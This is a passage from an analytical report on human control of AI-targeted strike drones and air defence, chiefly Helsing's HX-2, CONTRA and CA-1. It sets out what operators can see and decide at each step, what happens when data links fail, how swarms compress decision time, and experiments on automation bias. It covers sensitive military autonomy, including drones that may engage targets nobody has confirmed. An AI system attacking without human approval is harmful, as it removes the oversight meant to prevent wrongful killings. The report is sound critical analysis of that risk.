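 A soldier who worries about what a drone will find an hour after launch may simply have a good reason not to launch it.

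Hofstetter and Verbovszky do not name any function in GhostPlay's own software that came out of this process. The Smart Gepard is an illustration, so they explain how the tradition could influence a product but do not give a case in which it did.

### Two projects with research institutes

Larger companies have worked on military ethics with Fraunhofer, Germany's large applied research organisation. Airbus and a Fraunhofer institute set up a working group on the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System, a European project to combine a new fighter aircraft with drones. The defence ministry seems to have prompted the group's creation. The theologian Ellen Ueberschär writes in *Von Friedensethik, politischen Dilemmata und menschlicher Würde*, a paper for the group, that the ministry's concept study for the project required people from different parts of society to follow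 the development from ethical and legal angles.

Ueberschär welcomes the group but doubts that it can have much influence. Its members would need to know how the designers think about programming, rules of engagement and what the system should be able to do in order to give useful advice. The project keeps this information secret from them, for reasons she accepts. Without it, she warns, the group will stay vague and may turn into an *Ethikwaschmaschine*, an "ethics washing machine". If the group did gain influence, though, people could fairly ask who had given it a mandate to steer a project that answers to government and parliament.

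Ueberschär thinks the group's best chance lies in stirring up critical public debate. Her paper sketches questions for the group's discussions and identifies no part of the aircraft or its software that changed as a result. It directly challenges GhostPlay's approach, because she doubts that engineers can implement respect for human dignity technically. She welcomes ethics in the algorithms but writes that it is not enough, and that nobody should use the technology until meaningful human control is seriously guaranteed in every process.

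Ueberschär also makes demands of engineers, drawing on Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a theologian whom the Nazis murdered in 1945. He held that a doctor must be ready to oppose medical science in public if it threatens people. Her model is the group of nuclear physicists who publicly rejected nuclear weapons for West Germany in 1957 and accepted the chancellor's anger. Although she does not make the comparison, this resembles *Innere Führung* for civilians, since it forbids engineers to use their assigned task as an excuse. Helsing writes that it encourages critical questions from its employees. An engineer who said publicly that an interface pushes operators into approving targets would be a much harder test of that attitude.

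The second project concerned reconnaissance. The German military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the institute Fraunhofer IOSB published a white paper on AI that analyses images. The press release about it, Fraunhofer IOSB's *Whitepaper zur ethischen Verantwortung beim Einsatz von KI in der militärischen Aufklärung* (2025), lists three applications. One classifies ships at sea, another detects threats to a military camp, and the third assesses threats in a city while taking account of rules of engagement and the protection of civilians. The partners applied the principles of fairness, traceability, transparency and responsibility to each application, and concluded that responsible use is possible if developers and users follow them consistently.

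That conclusion depends heavily on its condition. A buyer would want to know whether a particular sensor system meets that condition, and the press release names no HENSOLDT product that changed. Hofstetter and Verbovszky object to lists of this kind. They think engineers should deliver transparency and robustness in any good software, and that ready-made lists discourage them from looking for the values at stake in a particular system. This seems a little harsh, because the city example at least forces developers to think about civilians. Still, the release presents human control as always assured once the AI is explainable and the control mechanisms are clear. That does not follow, because a soldier may have no time to read even an excellent explanation.

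### What the tradition would ask of an approval button

An approval button is compatible with *Innere Führung* only if soldiers can still act on their conscience, which means they must be able to understand what they are approving and to refuse.

Suppose a commander orders a corporal to attack tanks at the edge of a village. The drone finds a target, and the screen reads "main battle tank, 98.9 per cent", with twelve seconds left. The corporal thinks it might be a tractor, and she is formally free to refuse whatever the screen shows. If she can enlarge the image and see which features led to the label, she can judge the label for herself and, if the commander later asks why she refused, point to what she saw. But if the screen shows only the label and the number, she has only a vague feeling to set against them, and refusing will make her look timid or slow in the record.

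Högl and Jüngst, in *Innere Führung und Künstliche Intelligenz zusammen denken und gestalten*, support the demand that soldiers understand the AI they use. Eva Högl was then parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, who watches over soldiers' rights. They discuss Prometheus, crisis-warning software that the Bundeswehr has tested. It reduces more than 10,000 reports a day to about 50 relevant ones. They argue that soldiers who do not grasp even the basics of how it does this cannot make a decision in good conscience based on its results. They call for "*Innere Führung* by Design", meaning that developers consider the tradition from the start, as they already do with computer security.

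They propose this mainly for software that isn't used in weapons. For lethal weapons they state a simpler rule, that a human must make the final decision, because that is when a soldier's conscience matters most. But their argument about Prometheus surely applies even more strongly to these weapons. If soldiers need to understand how software sorts news reports, they also need to understand how a weapon's software distinguishes tanks from tractors.

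The Bundeswehr officers Bock and Schmarsow draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same tradition. In *Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden*, they call *Innere Führung* the perfect basis for using AI in command. They too reserve the final decision for a human, but they see neither a legal nor a military reason for people to supervise the machine's assessment of the situation. They think it is enough for the commander to reflect on the results. In their view, people who distrust soldiers in general will inevitably reject AI in soldiers' hands.

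Bock and Schmarsow base their case on speed and human error. People make more mistakes under time pressure, whereas AI, they write, suffers only from bad data. One of their examples is tank recognition, which soldiers now have to learn, practise and keep up to date as new vehicles appear. Image recognition software could identify tanks in real time. This would clearly reduce training, but a soldier who has never learned to recognise a tank cannot notice that the software has mislabelled one. Bock and Schmarsow also imagine a future in which only the projectile's flight time separates the report of an enemy from the hit. They add that a human must still be able to decide, though it is hard to see when. They conclude that the citizen in uniform has influence in every phase, including checking the machine's assessment. This conclusion is more cautious than some of the steps towards it.

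One could object that commanders have always relied on things they could not check. An officer in the GhostPlay interviews compared using AI to commanding from a tent ten kilometres behind the front. The commander orders the troops to take a position and is responsible for their not attacking the village beside it. The comparison is good on responsibility, but the troops can see the village, and they have consciences and a duty to stop if the order turns out to be criminal. When software takes over their part, the person at the button may be the only one left who can recognise a criminal order and stop, and so needs to see more than the commander in the tent did.

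A product can make *Innere Führung* impossible, but no manufacturer can supply everything it requires, because the army has to practise it. The officer who made the comparison with the tent also said that *Innere Führung* makes high demands on superiors, who must lead in a way that leaves soldiers room to act on moral grounds. A company can build a reject button and show the evidence behind a label, but it cannot stop a battalion from ranking operators by the number of targets they approve.

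Frank Werner, a reserve officer at a Bundeswehr-linked research institute in Hamburg, questions whether the human should keep this role at all. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, Werner (2026) argues mainly from consequences and the law of war. He thinks defenders of human control compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives correctly and masters fear and anger, and that real soldiers are not like this. Most of them already kill from a distance, with little opportunity for compassion. He rejects any concept of human control that rules out fully autonomous weapons on principle, and proposes "adaptive human control", which keeps people involved only where and as long as they bring a significant advantage.

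The point about the ideal soldier is fair, and it is also an objection to treating the approval button as a guarantee. Werner's numbers are less convincing because he compares figures that measure different things. One is an estimate that misidentification caused 50 to 70 per cent of civilian losses in Afghanistan, and the other is a claim that Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends targets, was right 90 per cent of the time. If soldiers identified 1,000 targets and got 10 wrong, they would be right 99 per cent of the time, yet those 10 errors could still cause most of the civilian deaths. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time would get 100 of the 1,000 wrong.

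Another objection would remain even with better numbers. An essay in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung collection argues that human dignity, on which *Innere Führung* rests, forbids treating people as objects in a calculation. It also argues that a purely algorithmic process leaves out the ethical side of a decision about life and death. Werner calls the belief that machines must never kill autonomously a matter of faith that argument cannot refute.

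The disagreement is smaller than it sounds for the drones in question, because Werner would now allow autonomous attacks only in closed-off areas at sea, in the air and in space, where he expects to find only combatants. He wants people to stay directly involved on land, where strike drones such as the HX-2 hunt vehicles, until machines follow the law of war better than humans do. He also suggests reversing the burden of proof after a suspected violation, so that soldiers, commanders, manufacturers and developers would all have to show that they had not known of anything that might have contributed to it. Helsing would then have to account for what it knew about its software's mistakes, even if a soldier had triggered the attack.

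## What a strike looks like step by step, and where a person decides

By the time an HX-2 operator can approve or reject a target, other people and several pieces of software have made most of the decisions in the attack. The value of the operator's decision depends on which options those earlier decisions left and on what the operator can see.

### An HX-2 attack

Three accounts together describe most of the steps in a strike. UAS Vision relays a press briefing by Helsing's co-founder Niklas Köhler. *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), from the German international broadcaster DW, follows a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk. *Unbemannte Systeme im Aufklärungs- & Wirkverbund* (2025), a sales paper from the Bavarian ground-robot maker ARX Robotics, covers a British exercise in Kenya.

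| Step | Who or what decides | What the operator can see | Documented way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target report | A person, or software that a person checks | Coordinates, a short description, sometimes images | Rejecting the report |
| Launch | A commander or the operator | The same report | Withholding the order |
| Flight | Software, with a pilot watching | Not documented | Breaking off the mission |
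| Search | Software looks for an object that fits the report | Probably the drone's camera image | Withholding confirmation |
| Confirmation | The operator | The object that the software selected | Withholding confirmation |
| Attack | Software | Perhaps the camera image, if the link holds | None documented |

The launch decision can be the best-informed decision in the attack. In Kenya, a tracked robot called Gereon stood beyond the British front line, up to 12 kilometres from its operator, and watched the route the British expected the enemy to take. Its software classified approaching vehicles and sent live video and positions to the command post, where the commander saw the images next to a recommendation from decision-support software. The HX-2 drones launched only after the commander had decided to attack, and the robot kept sending them the target's position and new images. ARX Robotics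 says all 15 missions succeeded, with only minutes between detection and hit.

At longer range, the report has more time to go out of date. The HX-2 reaches its top speed of 220 kilometres per hour only in the final approach, so it needs at least 14 minutes to reach a target 50 kilometres away. A lorry at 30 kilometres per hour covers seven kilometres in that time. Confirmation on arrival therefore matters more near Pokrovsk, where the crew was to fly the drone several dozen kilometres into occupied territory, than it did in Kenya. The decisions may also fall to different people. The Ukrainian crew waited hours for its superiors to order a launch, and it normally flies towards targets that reconnaissance drone pilots point out. Whoever orders the launch may count on the pilot to check the target, while the pilot may assume that someone has already checked it.

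During the search, automatic target recognition looks for the reported object. The crew's commander, call sign Black, told DW that the HX-2 can identify targets by itself but cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed. The software can therefore identify a burnt-out tank as a target, and the operator's confirmation is meant to catch this error. With a decent image, the operator can see scorch marks, or villagers stripping the wreck for scrap, and reject the target.

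The same interview suggests that practice has changed. In July 2025 Brünjes ruled out automatic target recognition for Ukraine, but about a year later Black's crew was confirming targets that the AI had selected. Ukraine may have changed its mind, or the crew may use the function only close to a reported position, where it is less likely to select a civilian vehicle.

ARX Robotics describes the confirmation step differently. Its paper lists autonomy for flight and "Zielbestätigung" (target confirmation) among the HX-2's features, and its account of the Kenyan exercise goes from the launch to the hit without mentioning an operator. Yet it calls the whole arrangement "man-in-the-loop". Perhaps "confirmation" only means that the drone compares what it sees with the report before a person approves the attack. But the person in the loop could also be the commander, who decided before the launch.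 ARX makes the ground robot, not the drone, so a brief entry in its paper is weak evidence against Köhler's account. The British army could say whether anyone looked at the target again after launch.

Even where an operator does confirm a strike, outsiders cannot tell how good the operator's picture is. The drone's sensor and datalink largely determine whether the operator sees a tank or a grey rectangle, and Helsing has not published details of the HX-2's seeker sensor or its datalink frequencies, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026). Helsing's ground stations do let an operator take control of a drone and designate a target, according to Rozouvan's *DSEI 2025* (2025). An operator with doubts might therefore be able to fly round for another look, which is far better than only being able to approve or reject the strike.

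After confirmation, the drone attacks by itself. Köhler said that the last three seconds, in which it can cover about 180 metres, decide whether it hits. But more than three seconds may pass between confirmation and impact, and a bus could pull up beside the target in that time. Most makers of such weapons advertise an "abort/wave-off" function for this situation, according to *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, a study of human control over strike drones. Köhler's account, as reported, doesn't mention one for the HX-2, but the drone may well have it, since a journalist could easily have left it out.

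### When the link fails

The steps so far assume that the drone and the operator can exchange data, but jamming near the front often prevents this. Rozouvan concludes in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK* that the HX-2 could still engage targets in that case. Brünjes said that it turns back instead, while Köhler and the crew near Pokrovsk describe an operator who confirms first.

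Whether these accounts really conflict depends on when the link fails.

| When the link fails | If every attack needs confirmation | If the drone may engage without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drone finds a target | It searches on or turns back | It searches on |
| After it finds a target, before the operator confirms | It does not attack | It attacks a target that nobody has confirmed |
| After the operator confirms | It completes the attack | It completes the attack |

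If the link fails before the drone has found anything, the accounts differ only about where it flies next, and the search itself harms nobody. If the drone carries on and finds a vehicle while the link is still down, the middle row applies.

The accounts are consistent about what happens if the data link fails after confirmation. Terminal guidance does not depend on the link, so the attack can continue. A person has already decided to engage that particular target, but the operator can no longer call off the attack.

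A drone with a human in the loop differs from one that chooses its own targets only in the middle row. Wccftech's *Helsing claims its HX-2 AI drones would deter a land invasion* quotes Helsing as saying that onboard AI can "search for, re-identify and engage targets" without a signal or a "continuous data connection". Whether a person chooses the target depends largely on what "continuous" and "re-identify" mean here.

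A drone without a continuous connection may still connect occasionally. If it needs only a few seconds of contact to send a picture and receive approval, it can cope with heavy jamming and still wait for the operator's decision. On this reading, Helsing's advertising and its promise about human approval are both true.

"Re-identify" implies that someone identified the target earlier. That may have been the operator, before the link failed, or whoever wrote the target report. If the identification came from the report, the launch order is the approval, and the drone only has to find something that matches. Suppose a reconnaissance drone reports a tank beside a barn, and twenty minutes later an HX-2 arrives without a link and finds a tank there. It is probably the same tank, but it could be one that Ukrainian soldiers have just captured and are towing away. Confirmation after launch is meant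 to catch such a case.

More recent descriptions make both claims together. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* (2026) says that the drone works even when jamming cuts off its operator, and that a human stays in the loop for all strike decisions. Both can be true only if the drone never attacks in the situation described in the middle row. Army Recognition puts the operator "in or on" the loop, which is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because a human on the loop has no control over the drone once the link has failed.

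Public sources do not show how long an HX-2 waits for an answer, or whether a customer can change what the drone does when none comes. An army has a reason to want it to attack anyway, because a drone that turns back has failed to attack and is lost unless it can land safely. The more the enemy jams, the more often drones will turn back. Public sources also do not show whether a confirmation expires. If the drone loses sight of a confirmed tank behind trees and a similar tank comes out on the other side, the software might treat the second tank as the confirmed target.

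### One operator, several drones

Helsing's Altra software lets one person direct several HX-2s by automating much of the work around the attack. According to Rozouvan, Altra generates a plan for the swarm, teams on the ground prepare and launch the drones, and onboard AI processes the sensor data and sends a picture of the situation up the chain of command.

Altra also connects to Systematic's command system, SitaWare, which more than 50 nations use. In the partnership described by Systematic (2025), SitaWare users develop target lists, write orders, assign strike drones and keep aircraft out of each other's way. Data from the drones feed every step from nominating targets to assessing damage. This is efficient, but it makes labelling errors hard to notice. If a drone labels a harvester as a rocket launcher, the label may appear on the target list, in the order and in the suggested weapon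 assignment, so the operator sees three matching entries that all come from one detection.

Helsing lists two kinds of attack among the uses of a swarm: attacks with "controlled time-on-target", in which the drones strike at planned times, and saturation attacks, in which there are too many drones for the defenders to stop. Both tend to bring several drones to their targets at once, so the requests for confirmation arrive together.

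Suppose six drones each find a different target within one minute, and one operator has to answer all six before the minute is over. The operator has ten seconds per decision if they start at once and do nothing else. In that time they have to find the right video window, look at the object and its surroundings, compare them with the report and press a button. The ten-second figure is calculated from this hypothetical example, not measured from how people work with Altra.

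The operator could also take longer and let the drones wait. Suppose a proper look takes 25 seconds and a new target appears every ten seconds. The operator finishes with the sixth target 150 seconds after the first one appeared, so the sixth drone has waited 100 seconds for a decision. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres per hour moves more than 800 metres. Taking longer improves each judgment, but some targets get away, and the delays disrupt any plan for a simultaneous strike.

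The number of decisions depends on the number of targets rather than drones. If all six drones attack one radar station, the operator could reasonably make one decision for all of them and spend the whole minute on it. But a function that releases six drones with one click would also work when the drones have found six different vehicles. When Helsing announced swarms under single operators, it did not say whether each target needs its own confirmation.

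The time that Altra saves elsewhere in a mission does not help in the minute when the drones all arrive together. An army could stagger the arrivals or give each operator fewer drones. Experiments on people who supervise such systems can help determine how many drones one operator can handle.

### Virtus and FV-014

The human role is different in the best-documented attack with Stark's Virtus, a Ukrainian strike on a camouflaged howitzer. Calibre Defence's *Recce-Strike insights from Quantum Systems and Stark* reconstructs the strike from video footage and interviews with managers of both companies. A small squad, working from one or two pickup trucks, sent up a Vector reconnaissance drone and saw a gun barrel sticking out of a treeline. The squad decided on its own to attack, fitted a warhead to the Virtus and launched it. Once it was in the area, the operator clicked on its camera image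 to guide it roughly towards the target, until the onboard AI locked on and took over the final approach.

This operator pointed at the target instead of confirming a suggested one. Somebody can confirm a box on a screen without really looking, but would find it much harder to click on a gun barrel in a treeline without having seen it. The AI might still lock on to something next to the barrel by mistake.

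Fewer people took part than in Kenya. These squads work without approval from a higher command and control both drones from the same laptop, which makes them fast and hard to find. It also means that a handful of soldiers near the front find the target, decide to attack it and guide the drone, without anyone further back to ask whether they might be wrong.

Clicking requires a data link, and the Vector relayed the signal from high above the Virtus. According to Calibre Defence, without that relay and with satellite navigation also jammed, the Virtus would have had to search much longer for its target, and its battery would have limited the search. This seems to imply that a Virtus can search for a target without guidance from its operator. Whether it may then attack is the same open question as for the HX-2, and the conflicting accounts of the Virtus's confirmation step do not answer it.

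Stark is clearer about what happens when there is no attack. If the Virtus finds no target or cannot engage one, it can fly back and land by itself, according to Army Recognition's *Stark Virtus German VTOL kamikaze drone shaped by battlefield experience in Ukraine*. That matters for human control because a crew that gets its drone back loses less by calling off an attack. But the crew is also under pressure in the moment. Josef Kranawetvogl, a Stark manager and former Bundeswehr officer, said that a crew gets only one approach, after which the enemy is warned and gone. Stark's Minerva software also lets one operator run several drones, so the arithmetic for Altra applies here too. Stark's report on its swarm trials with the Bundeswehr leaves out who approved the attacks.

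Rheinmetall's brief description of the FV-014 offers much less to compare, because it gives no sequence of steps between finding a target and attacking it. The drone can fly for 70 minutes, which would leave time for careful confirmation of a target or for a long search after the link has failed, but the flight time doesn't show how the drone works.

### CONTRA and the speed of air defence

On 26 October 2026 Helsing presented CONTRA, an air defence system against drones and cruise missiles. According to *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* (Safronov, 2026), it can engage hundreds or thousands of targets at the same time, and it "autonomously decides on target interception while maintaining human oversight". This differs from the promise about the HX-2, because a person who oversees a decision does not necessarily make it.

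Helsing is developing two interceptors for the system. The AD-1 Inferno flies at more than 700 kilometres per hour, and the rocket-powered AD-2 Ambush should reach twice the speed of sound, as Linnemann (2026), in *CONTRA*, reports from the presentation. Safronov writes that the AD-1 launches immediately when the system detects a target. If so, its launch is automatic, whereas a person orders the launch of an HX-2. Ground radar stations then send the interceptor guidance commands, so a person could in principle still call it off in flight. CONTRA can also keep working when communication channels fail, and it is uncertain whether a person could still intervene then.

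Another rough calculation shows why Helsing would not promise individual approval. Suppose radar first detects 300 drones when they are 30 kilometres away and approaching at 600 kilometres per hour. They would arrive in three minutes. A single operator approving each interception would have 0.6 seconds per target, and even twenty operators dividing the targets among them would have only 12 seconds for each. If the only alternative to automatic interception were letting most of the drones through, few people under attack would choose it.

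Approval also matters less morally here, because an attack drone or a cruise missile has nobody on board and shooting it down usually protects people. Serious mistakes, such as hitting an airliner or a friendly aircraft, or dropping wreckage on a town, are rarer. People can reduce these risks beforehand by setting the area and the types of target and by closing the airspace to civilian traffic. A human who can halt the whole system then has a real function, even without looking at each target.

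Other makers describe the human role more precisely. Airbus' *Bird of Prey* (2026) explains that the interceptor drone system of that name prompts the operator for permission to engage, then proceeds once the operator agrees or, in some set-ups, if the operator does not intervene. Airbus thus openly offers customers a choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Germany awards multi-hundred-million-euro contract to TYTAN Technologies for interceptor drones*, TYTAN automates most of the process but leaves key decisions to people, such as the launch or the authorisation to destroy the target in the final phase. Helsing's term "human oversight" would fit any of these arrangements.

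A CONTRA interceptor that misses its target can turn round and attack again, and Scherf spoke of assigning new targets to deal with clever attackers, as Linnemann reports. A second pass at the same missile hardly needs a new approval, but switching to a different target is a new engagement decision, which software would presumably make.

The other is that CONTRA runs on Altra and can also control the HX-2. Scherf said that the strike drones should become part of such a system. That is harmless if they serve as interceptors, which Army Recognition considers possible for the HX-2 against slower drones. But the same software would then direct both weapons that are allowed to act without individual approval and weapons that are not, and the HX-2 could be in either group, depending on its mission. Helsing would need a rule based on the target rather than the weapon, so that an HX-2 that chases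 a drone over a border and loses it is not free to attack a lorry on the ground instead.

### CA-1 Europa and the distance of a deep strike

CA-1 Europa is an uncrewed combat aircraft of about four tonnes that Helsing is developing with its subsidiary Grob Aircraft. Helsing plans to fly the attack version for the first time in early 2027. It wants to deliver the first aircraft to the Bundeswehr before 2030, according to *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026). Nobody can yet observe how the aircraft attacks, so the evidence consists of plans.

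Helsing's *CA-1 Europa Autonomous Uncrewed Combat Aerial Vehicle* describes a planned aircraft for "fully autonomous operations in contested and denied environments", which can fly alone or in a swarm. Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025) calls pilots an operational constraint and an unacceptable risk in such environments, and proposes shifting combat power from pilot skill to software. Neither text explains who approves an attack. Janes reports that Helsing will also supply a command system with which operators plan, control and monitor missions, including precision strikes deep in enemy territory. "Fully autonomous" may therefore refer only to the flying, as it largely does for the HX-2, but Helsing has not said publicly whether it also covers attacks.

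Its partners have said more about a related aircraft. When Airbus (2024) announced that Helsing would supply AI for its Wingman, a drone that accompanies a crewed fighter, its defence chief Mike Schoellhorn said that the fighter pilots give the orders and always have the authority to decide. Scherf said in the same announcement that a human would always be in the loop, but that the most dangerous parts of a mission would need a high degree of autonomy. The most dangerous part of a strike mission is often the attack, which is also the part that people most want a human to decide. A Wingman has a pilot nearby, but a CA-1 on its own deep strike has only a data link to the ground, which the enemy will try to jam.

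Helsing's software is already technically able to make such decisions. In a test over the Baltic Sea, its Centaur AI flew a Gripen E fighter against another Gripen flown by a human pilot. Ukrinform reports that once the pilot on board had switched Centaur on, it made all decisions about manoeuvres and target engagement. Because this was a test with a pilot in the cockpit, it shows what the software can do but does not establish who will make these decisions on the CA-1. The test also involved combat beyond visual range, where a human pilot would mostly have relied on the same sensor data.

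In a deep strike, how much a person can decide before take-off depends largely on whether the target can move. A person can study pictures of an ammunition depot for days and approve the attack in advance, because the depot will still be there when the aircraft arrives. Armies have long used cruise missiles this way. If the target is a mobile missile launcher, a person can approve only a type of vehicle and an area in advance. The aircraft then has to find the launcher, and if its link has failed by then, the same question arises as when an HX-2 has found a target without a confirmation.

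The CA-1 has one advantage over the HX-2 in that situation. As a combat aircraft, it can fly home with its weapons and try again the next day, whereas a strike drone that doesn't attack may be lost anyway. Operators would therefore give up less per mission by following a strict rule of "no link, no attack" with the CA-1 than with a strike drone, at least against targets that can wait a day.

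## Experiments on how well people supervise AI targeting

Helsing gives no figures for how much mental load, fatigue, interface design and the AI's apparent reliability affect how closely an operator checks it. Experiments can test all four factors, and researchers have recently run several with soldiers, cadets and aircrew.

### Wrong targets among right ones

Suppose targeting software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong, say tractors labelled as tanks. If nobody checks, the drones attack all 10. An operator who catches 4 of the 10 permits 6 wrong attacks, and one who catches 8 permits 2. With either operator, a company could truthfully say that a human approves every strike.

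An experiment has to measure how often operators reject the 90 correct proposals as well as how often they approve the 10 wrong ones. An operator who rejects 40 of the 100 at random will on average catch 4 of the wrong ones but also reject 36 correct ones, which are real tanks. Automation bias leads people to approve wrong proposals, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, leads them to reject correct ones. Algorithm aversion can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*.

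### Civilians and cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the study usually cited on automation bias in military decisions, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

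People who knew least about AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people who know more understand its limits. That is plausible, but the differences are modest, and switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

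The more recent study by Kahn and colleagues distinguishes switches to a correct answer from switches to a wrong one. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In only those trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

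The study cannot establish that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task itself. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores and AI knowledge, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The civilians also took part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

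Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is probably too strong. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44 per cent of them with an AI). The count therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

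Another problem in applying these results to drones is that participants judged the aircraft before they heard the AI's view, so they had an opinion of their own to weigh against it. The operator of an HX-2 instead sees an object that the software has already selected. The experiments may therefore understate how readily drone operators would accept a wrong target.

### When there is nothing left to check

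People deferred to AI far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, in which Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

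When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and the 423 in the second did so in 67.3 per cent. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. This happened even though the robot had said it could be wrong and participants had been reminded that mistakes could kill children.

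These people probably gave way so much more often than the cadets mainly because they had no means of checking. In the easier aircraft rounds, anyone who looked closely could find the answer in the picture. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to go on, and those who reversed their answers had been less sure of them to begin with (49 on a scale to 100, against 66 for those who kept theirs). Holbrook and colleagues did not mean to copy how armies identify targets, so the percentages don't carry over to real drones, but drone operators may well also give way more often when they can't check. An operator who sees a sharp image of a tank is in roughly the cadets' position, while one who sees a grey rectangle is closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

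### The effect of a good record

Another of Helsing's factors is how reliable the AI seems, which depends partly on what people have seen it do. Two experiments gave participants very different experiences of the AI's reliability.

One experiment comes from the Australian Defence Force Academy. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched short video clips of a person carrying a weapon or a harmless object and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct AI label on the screen, some a wrong one and some none. The labels had no significant effect among the first 54 cadets, who saw clear footage, so the researchers blurred the footage for another 27 cadets. They again found no significant effect.

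The cadets' decisions left room for improvement. One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, a cadet who saw clear footage of a person in military clothing with a wrong label had a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle, but only a 32 per cent chance if the person held the camera. This means most cadets would have shot the person with the camera. Labels are supposed to prevent this kind of mistake, but correct labels did not measurably improve the cadets' decisions.

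Part of the explanation may be that the labels were wrong as often as they were right. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed, and labels that people have learned to ignore neither mislead nor help them. The cadets also had about 20 seconds per clip, which some found so long that they felt no urgency.

Software good enough for an army to buy would be right much more often, and people would learn to rely on it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on this kind of reliance. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per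 cent. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

Drone operators who did as well as the very experienced radiologists would catch four or five of the 10 wrong targets, and those who did as badly as the inexperienced ones would catch two. This is only a rough guide, because reading a mammogram is a different skill from recognising a tank. Still, it suggests that the operator who catches four of the 10 need not be lazy or badly trained.

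It also means that better software can lead to more wrong attacks. Suppose an improved version proposes 4 wrong targets out of 100 instead of 10. If the operator caught 8 of the 10 but now trusts the software more and catches 1 of the 4, wrong attacks rise from 2 to 3. It is uncertain whether this would happen with a real weapon, but Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

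### Workload and fatigue

The evidence on workload is fairly consistent. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), people classified objects as hostile or non-hostile in two-minute rounds. Their performance matched quite well a simple model in which each object takes 12 seconds to classify properly, so people classify up to ten objects properly and the rest at random.

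The operator of six drones in the previous section had ten seconds per target, slightly less than these participants needed. If the load doubles to 20 objects in two minutes, half the decisions become coin tosses. Of 10 wrong targets, about five would be decided this way, and two or three of those would be approved even if the operator made no mistakes on the rest.

People may also rely more on the machine when they are short of time. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 participants had 10, 5 or 2 seconds to judge whether two faces matched, before seeing facial recognition software's decision. They relied on the software more when they had less time. An operator's check may therefore weaken when many targets arrive at once, which is when an army would most want to use a swarm.

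In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British House of Lords committee, international relations professor Christian Enemark suggests that designers could deliberately limit how fast the AI processes information so that it does not overwhelm people. That would probably help, but manufacturers seem unlikely to advertise it, since customers buy these systems partly for their speed.

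The effect of fatigue is less clear. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a civilian study, people had to step in when automation missed a problem. They were 1.40 times less likely to fix it for each point their fatigue rose above its usual level, and 1.75 times less likely for each point on the workload scale.

But an experiment with 36 American service members found no such decline. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept them awake for more than 24 hours. The participants, all trained for the task, searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats while software highlighted suspicious spots. Their accuracy with the software held up through the night, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

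We can't conclude that the software protected them from fatigue, because they worked without it only once, when they were still alert. They might have managed just as well without it all night. The finding about confidence is more worrying for drones. An operator who is unsure can fly round for another look or ask a colleague, but a tired operator may not notice that they are unsure.

### Training helps, explanations might

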